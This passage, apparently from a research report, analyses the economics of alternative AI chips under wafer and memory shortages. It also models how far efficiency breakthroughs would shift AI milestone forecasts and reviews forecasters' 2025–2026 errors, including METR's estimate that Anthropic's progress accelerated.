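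| Chips with a model built in (Taalas) | HBM | Wafers, and a new production run for every model |
| Chips that calculate inside memory (d-Matrix) | Some of the electricity | Space on the chip for both memory and arithmetic |
| Servers with large amounts of other memory (Majestic Labs) | HBM | Other memory, which AI demand has also made more expensive |

SRAM designs need considerably more silicon. A model with a trillion 8-bit parameters fills 23 of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips. Four GB300s can hold the same model, and their eight large pieces of silicon take up less than one wafer, so the Cerebras system needs at least 23 times as many wafers. The difference per token is smaller because the Cerebras system produces answers much faster.

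The 23 wafers would cost about $400,000 before testing or assembly, at Epoch AI's median price of $17,500 for a 5-nanometre wafer. Four GB300s sell for roughly $170,000, so the SRAM system would have to do well over twice as much work as four GB300s to justify the cost of its wafers alone.

SRAM is more attractive when HBM is the scarcest input, as it is now. According to Epoch AI, HBM costs more than four times as much as the processors in the main AI chips. A company that can't get enough HBM for more GPUs could also buy SRAM chips, without reducing overall GPU production. But that would help less if TSMC's wafers ran short too.

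Cerebras also relies on a process that TSMC developed specially to connect the parts of a whole-wafer chip. Even if ordinary wafers were plentiful, TSMC would have to expand its capacity for that process before Cerebras could grow very quickly.

### What a tenfold better chip would add in a year

If buyers spent 5% of a year's budget on a chip with ten times the usual performance per dollar, they would get 1.45 times as much computing power as they would without it, because the new chip would add 0.5 and the usual chips would still provide 0.95. If they spent 20% on it, they would get 2.8 times as much.

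Even a 5% share would be a strong first year for a new chip. Amazon's Trainium2 and Google's TPU v6e together had about that share at the end of 2025, and both companies could use the chips in their own data centres.

The 45% applies only to chips bought that year. When sales grow 2.5-fold a year, the latest year's purchases make up about 60% of all the computing power ever sold. Raising them by 45% therefore raises the total by 27%, about as much as it normally grows in three months. Developers also keep training frontier models on older chips. Epoch AI found that the last frontier model trained on a leading chip typically came out 3.9 years after the chip did.

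The calculation also counts only the price of chips, which, as Epoch AI's *AI chip sales* notes, excludes the large cost of servers, networks and buildings. Suppose chips are 60% of the cost of an installed system, and the new chip needs as much other equipment per unit of computing power as the old one. A system with the new chip then costs 0.06 + 0.4 = 0.46 times as much per unit of computing power, so it is only 2.2 times better value. Spending 5% of the year's budget on such systems would raise the total computing power bought that year by 6%. If the new chip needed less other equipment per unit of computing power, the increase would be between 6% and 45%.

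A fixed supply of wafers changes the answer again. Assume that AI companies already use all the wafers they can get, so every wafer for the new chip comes from an old one. The new chip still provides 0.5 units of computing power, where 1 is the old yearly total. If it gets r times as much computing power from each wafer, it uses 0.5 ÷ r of the wafers, and the rest go to old chips:

total computing power = 0.5 + (1 − 0.5 ÷ r)

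The same formula works for a fixed supply of electricity, with r as computing power per watt. The table gives results for a chip that is always ten times better per dollar.

| Computing power per wafer or per watt, compared with the old chip | Change in computing power bought that year |
|---|---|
| 10 times | +45% |
| 2 times | +25% |
| The same | 0% |
| Half | −50% |

If the new chip is cheap only because its designer accepts a smaller profit, each wafer provides no more computing power, so the total doesn't change. Buyers would pay less for the same amount, or the manufacturer would raise its prices. If electricity were the limit, Jalapeño's measured advantage of 1.5 to 1.9 times per kilowatt would correspond to a gain of 17–24%.

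Designs that need a lot of silicon could run short of wafers. In the last row, a chip that got half as much computing power from each wafer would use up AI companies' whole supply of wafers and leave none for GPUs. In practice, AI companies would try to outbid other industries. They used 12% of the world's advanced wafers in 2025. Buying the new chips and 95% of the old ones would raise that to about 23%, leaving other industries with about an eighth fewer. That seems possible for a company with enough money, but it would be harder in 2026, when wafers were already short.

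### Evidence for a faster spread

Google's TPUs show how quickly shipments of a custom chip can grow once it has suppliers and customers. Broadcom shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power shipped doubled to the equivalent of 2 million H100s. Most of that growth came from making more chips, since the newer, more powerful ones raised computing power per chip by only about a fifth. Broadcom evidently got enough wafers, memory and packaging despite the shortages.

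Growth in a single quarter is a poor guide to growth over the following year. Broadcom's revenue from AI chips, including networking chips, was $16.7 billion in its third quarter, and it forecast a 30% rise to $21.7 billion in the fourth. Fierce Network's *Broadcom predicts AI chip revenue to double in 2027* (2026) reports that Broadcom's chief executive thinks the AI business may double over the next year. Doubling every quarter would mean 16-fold growth over a year. With HBM nearly sold out, some of the memory in the extra TPUs may also have been diverted from other chips. H100-equivalents count only peak speed with 8-bit numbers, so they are a rough measure of useful capacity (Epoch AI).

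TPUs are also an old product line, so Nvidia's B300, the processor in the GB300, is better evidence about new chips. It came out in 2025, and by January 2026 it brought in most of Nvidia's AI revenue, while the H100's share had fallen below 10% (The Decoder). So a new chip can take over most of a company's sales in about a year if the company already has the suppliers, software and customers. A start-up has to find all of these, which is one reason AMD's purchase of Taalas and Nvidia's licence for Groq's technology could matter more than either start-up's own sales.

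Financing can also speed up the spread of custom chips. CRN reports that Broadcom and two investment companies, Apollo and Blackstone, plan to support more than 20 gigawatts of computing for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion will fund a one-gigawatt project for Anthropic. At that rate, 20 gigawatts would cost $700 billion, which few newcomers could raise.

AI may shorten the design stage. Chip designers work with a library of small standard circuits, which they have to redraw for each new manufacturing process. Bill Dally, Nvidia's chief scientist, said in 2026 that this used to take eight people at Nvidia about ten months, and that an AI tool now does it overnight on one GPU. He said the tool's circuits match or beat the human designs in size, power and delay. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, expects AI to shorten the full design cycle from about 18 months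 to weeks.

Investors have put $335 million into Ricursive Intelligence, a start-up that wants to automate the whole design process, at a valuation of $4 billion. But Dally's example covers one task among many, and Dean's estimate is a prediction. Jalapeño is better evidence that a complete design can go from idea to chip quickly, although OpenAI worked with Broadcom, which had years of experience with custom chips.

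Faster design would mainly shorten the early part of a chip's path to volume production. If design time fell from 18 months to one and Jalapeño's 18-month build-up to volume stayed the same, the total would fall from three years to 19 months. Engineers could also move a chip more easily to a manufacturing process with spare capacity. But a factory would still take years to build, and if faster design let many more companies finish chips, they would all compete for the same wafers, memory and packaging.

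## How far a breakthrough would move a forecast

Many forecasts date a milestone by the effective compute it needs. If a breakthrough multiplies effective compute by ten, the milestone arrives earlier by the time ordinary growth would have taken to supply the same tenfold increase. For a one-off gain of m, with effective compute growing by a factor of g a year:

years gained = ln(m) ÷ ln(g)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. Training compute has grown about fivefold a year and many forecasters assume threefold annual growth in efficiency, so g is 5 × 3 = 15. Since ln(10) is 2.30 and ln(15) is 2.71, a tenfold gain brings the date forward by 0.85 years, or about 10 months. A hundredfold gain equals two successive tenfold gains, so it brings the date forward by about 20 months.

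The same gain is worth less time when the trend is faster, and more when it is slower:

| Growth in effective compute | g | Tenfold gain | Hundredfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year instead of threefold | 50 | 7 months | 14 months |
| Current trend | 15 | 10 months | 20 months |
| Spending stops growing | 4.5 | 18 months | 3.1 years |
| Spending stops growing and efficiency slows in proportion | 2.0 | 3.4 years | 6.9 years |

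If spending stopped growing, companies could still buy 1.49 times as much computing power each year for the same money. Efficiency gains would probably slow too, because researchers need compute for their experiments. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) assumes that growth in efficiency follows growth in experimental compute. In its model, halving the growth rate of compute also halves the growth rate of AI's time horizons.

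Under OpenAI's own spending projections, in which growth slows from about 2028, the model's forecast for AI that can do month-long tasks with a 50% success rate moves from 2029 to 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. A slowdown in spending can therefore move a forecast date much further than a hundredfold breakthrough would at today's growth rate.

### One-off gains and faster growth

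A one-off gain brings every later milestone forward by the same amount of time, whether it was forecast for 2030 or 2040. A lasting rise in the growth rate brings distant milestones forward by more than near ones.

Suppose specialised chips made price-performance grow 2.22 times a year instead of 1.49, which is two years of normal progress every year. If money is the only limit on how much computing power companies can buy, g rises from 15 to about 22. For a milestone T years away:

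years gained = T × (1 − ln(old g) ÷ ln(new g))

If the pace of chip progress doubled permanently, a milestone five years away would arrive about eight months early, and one ten years away about 15 months early. The faster pace would take more than six years to match a single tenfold gain today. The effect is modest because most growth in effective compute comes from higher spending and better methods.

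### When the formula gives the wrong answer

The formula treats better methods and more compute as interchangeable. Whitfill and colleagues checked a related assumption by comparing models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each of which used nearly the same training methods throughout. Time horizons rose fairly steadily over a roughly 10,000-fold range of training compute, at a similar rate in both families. A single slope explained 91% of the variation within families, or 95% after the researchers corrected for how each model divided compute between parameters and data. They do not consider the evidence decisive, because it covers only two families and the improvement seemed to level off for the largest models.

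A better method may also help with only part of training. Magic's claimed fiftyfold gain would move a forecast by 17 months if it applied to everything a frontier company does in training, but by three months if it applied only to pre-training and post-training took half the compute.

Part of any gain would also have come from ordinary progress. On private code, Magic's model needed 31 times less compute than Kimi K2, which came out about 14 months earlier. At threefold a year, efficiency should have improved 3.6-fold in that time. The remaining, unexpected gain of 8.6-fold is worth nine to ten months of progress, compared with 15 months for the full 31-fold gain. A tenfold gain over two-year-old methods would be worth only about two weeks, because efficiency should have improved ninefold by then.

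Companies rarely all adopt a new chip at once. If a tenfold better chip accounted for 5% of spending, the industry would have 45% more computing power, which would be worth less than two months of progress if spread evenly. A company that did all its training on the new chip would gain the full ten months.

A breakthrough also affects later research, which the formula leaves out. Whitfill and colleagues use a standard economic equation in which new ideas get harder to find as methods improve. Applied to a sudden tenfold gain in efficiency, it implies that later progress will be slower until research compute has grown enough to compensate, so the lead eventually disappears. This is plausible if researchers would have found the breakthrough later anyway, but less so for an invention like the Transformer, which made many further improvements possible. Cheaper chips help more in this model because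 they also let researchers run more experiments. A tenfold gain in computing power is then worth ln(10) ÷ ln(5) years, or about 17 months.

### Adding a small chance of a large jump

A forecaster who thinks a breakthrough is possible but unlikely would do better to make a separate forecast for each scenario, weighted by that scenario's probability, than to move the central date by the full 10 or 20 months.

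Suppose a milestone is five years away on the current trend. A forecaster sees a 10% chance of a hundredfold gain beyond the trend within the next year, and a 20% chance that spending stops growing after two years while efficiency keeps improving threefold a year. Within each scenario, other uncertainties follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 years.

| Scenario | Probability | Median date | Chance of arrival within 3 years | Chance of taking more than 8 years |
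|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend continues | 70% | 5.0 years | 9% | 2% |
| Hundredfold gain | 10% | 3.3 years | 42% | 0.1% |
| Spending stops growing | 20% | 7.4 years | 0.2% | 35% |
| All three combined | 100% | 5.2 years | 11% | 9% |

The combined median is slightly later than the trend alone implies, even though the forecast includes a very large breakthrough. If the forecaster left out the spending scenario and gave its 20% to the trend, the median would be 4.85 years, less than two months earlier than the trend. The chance of arrival within three years would rise from 9% to 12%, which matters to someone preparing for an early arrival even though the median barely moves.

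Underestimating the compute a milestone needs can also throw a forecast off by more than overestimating it. A milestone that needs a hundredth of the expected compute arrives 20 months early at today's growth rate, but one that needs a hundred times more arrives almost seven years late if growth has slowed to twofold a year by then. In reply to a reader's question, AI Futures Project gave an expected slowdown in compute and staff growth as one reason its forecasts have a long tail of late dates.

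### How forecasters allow for surprises

Current forecasting models rarely include a separate term for a new chip or training method. An exception is Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model*, which estimates how much compute it would take to train a model to imitate human reasoning. Epoch's model shifts its estimates down because someone might find a more efficient route, scaling them by 5/7 around 10²⁵ FLOP. If this scaling is logarithmic, a requirement of 10³² FLOP becomes 10³⁰, a hundredfold reduction equivalent to about 20 months of progress at the current trend.

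Members of the AI Futures Project adjust their model's results by judgement. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, in December 2025 Eli Lifland moved his median for fully automated coding from late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for data shortages and unknown mistakes in the model. He moved the date by which he was 90% confident it would happen from 2062 to 2085. Daniel Kokotajlo added a year to his dates and widened the range in both directions. Both treated unknown factors as, on balance, a reason to expect later dates.

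These adjustments shift the forecast as much as a major breakthrough would. When the group replaced its earlier model that year, the forecast for superhuman coding moved three to five years later, mostly because of changes to the model rather than new evidence. Even three years of growth at the current rate would be a gain of more than 3,000 times.

The group has since looked for measures that don't depend on time horizons. One is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) estimates how quickly the uplift minus one doubles. If engineers work 1.5 times as fast with AI, one doubling makes them twice as fast and another makes them three times as fast. This measure would reflect the benefit of a breakthrough from any source, but only after the breakthrough had happened.

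Surveys of experts usually collect a date, a probability or a test score, so the answers don't show how much each person allowed for a breakthrough, if at all.

### What forecasters missed in 2025 and 2026

Recent forecasts show how large ordinary errors are. The 2022 tournament in which superforecasters underestimated training costs also included experts in various fields and questions about AI capabilities. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares some of the answers from its 169 participants with what happened. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* does the same for a survey about 2025, in which most of the 421 respondents expected rapid progress.

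The Forecasting Research Institute later set up a panel of experts. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives the panel's forecast for LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) scores the predictions he made as a panel member, including one for FrontierMath, a mathematics test.

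| What people forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| AI wins gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 (2022 tournament) | 2.3% chance from superforecasters, 8.6% from experts | Gold-level result in July 2025 |
| Cybench, a test of hacking skills, end of 2025 (survey median) | 62% | 82% |
| SWE-bench Verified, a software test, end of 2025 (survey median) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 (survey median) | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
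| LiveCodeBench Pro, 2026 (expert panel median) | 14% | At least 33% |
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 (Todd) | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |

Most of these people expected too little progress, for fairly ordinary reasons. Many survey respondents assumed revenue would double or triple in a year, but it grew 4.8-fold. Some who underestimated Cybench scores had not extended the existing trend, and others thought companies would be reluctant to publish high scores on hacking. Todd was unsure whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so his forecasts often fell halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also thought he had misjudged the start of the curve, where a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

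None of these explanations involves a new chip or a sudden fall in training costs. The reasoning models of 2024 are a partial exception, since they helped start the faster trend that Todd doubted. In the 2022 tournament, individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended current trends. That result is less impressive because it covers all the tournament's topics, and many questions concerned quantities that change slowly.

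Some forecasts predicted faster progress than occurred, including the survey's median forecast for SWE-bench Verified and the 2022 tournament's forecasts for green hydrogen and for removing carbon dioxide from the air. In February 2026, the AI 2027 team judged that progress had been about two-thirds as fast as they had expected, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Todd cites a later estimate of 70–90%.

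The same group then made a large error in the other direction. After its staff spent 11 weeks studying AI research at Anthropic, METR estimated in November 2026 that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR was confident that training compute hadn't grown faster and thought most of the acceleration came from using AI in research.

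Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's estimates that AI was speeding up progress to 1.7 times what it would otherwise have been. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had implied less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. Kokotajlo had put a 50% chance on AI replacing all of a company's human researchers before 2029. The whole group now expects this in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. They looked for the reason the model was wrong but reached no firm conclusion.

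If the pace of progress has doubled, a milestone that was five years away is now two and a half years away. That 30-month shift is three times the effect of a tenfold breakthrough at the old pace. Any later breakthrough would also save half as much time, so a tenfold gain would bring a milestone forward by about five months. If compute still grew fivefold a year and capability followed effective compute, training efficiency would have to improve about 45-fold a year, instead of threefold, to explain the change.

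There are good reasons to doubt the exact figure. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and that METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier results may have been understated, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others. Outsiders also can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). At 1.4 times the old pace, the five-year milestone would still be more than three and a half years away.

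### Signs of a real break

A claim of a tenfold or hundredfold gain deserves more weight in a forecast if several of these things happen:

- Someone with no stake in the product compares it with the best current rival, on tasks the developer didn't choose.
- The developer publishes results from training runs of several sizes, including some close to the frontier, and the gain holds or grows.
- The advantage survives post-training. A better base model should lead to better results on long, unfamiliar tasks, after the developer counts all the compute used.
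- Customers can buy the same quality and speed for much less from more than one supplier, and the suppliers aren't simply accepting lower profits.
- A frontier company trains its next leading model with the new method or chip. For a chip, large orders for wafers, memory and packaging should come first.
- The advantage lasts into the next generation of competing products.

A single year of fast improvement is weak evidence of a break in the trend. Price-performance doubled when buyers moved to Blackwell chips, by Epoch AI's measure, but that was only about a third more than the usual yearly gain.

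Epoch AI's capability index allows a rough estimate of how much a breakthrough would raise model scores. If the index's recent rise of 14 points a year corresponds to 15-fold annual growth in effective compute, a tenfold gain that a leading company fully used should lift the best score about 12 points above the trend, and a hundredfold gain about 24. A jump of that size would be hard to miss once the company released the model, and people inside the company might see it months earlier. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that someone who saw only Anthropic's public models could still argue that the company's rate of progress had not changed, apart from one step up.

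A lasting improvement in chips would be much harder to see in such an index. If price-performance grew by a factor of 2.22 a year instead of 1.49, the best score would rise about 16 points a year instead of 14. Ordinary variation between models could hide that difference for years, so the improvement would show up first in what companies pay for computing power.
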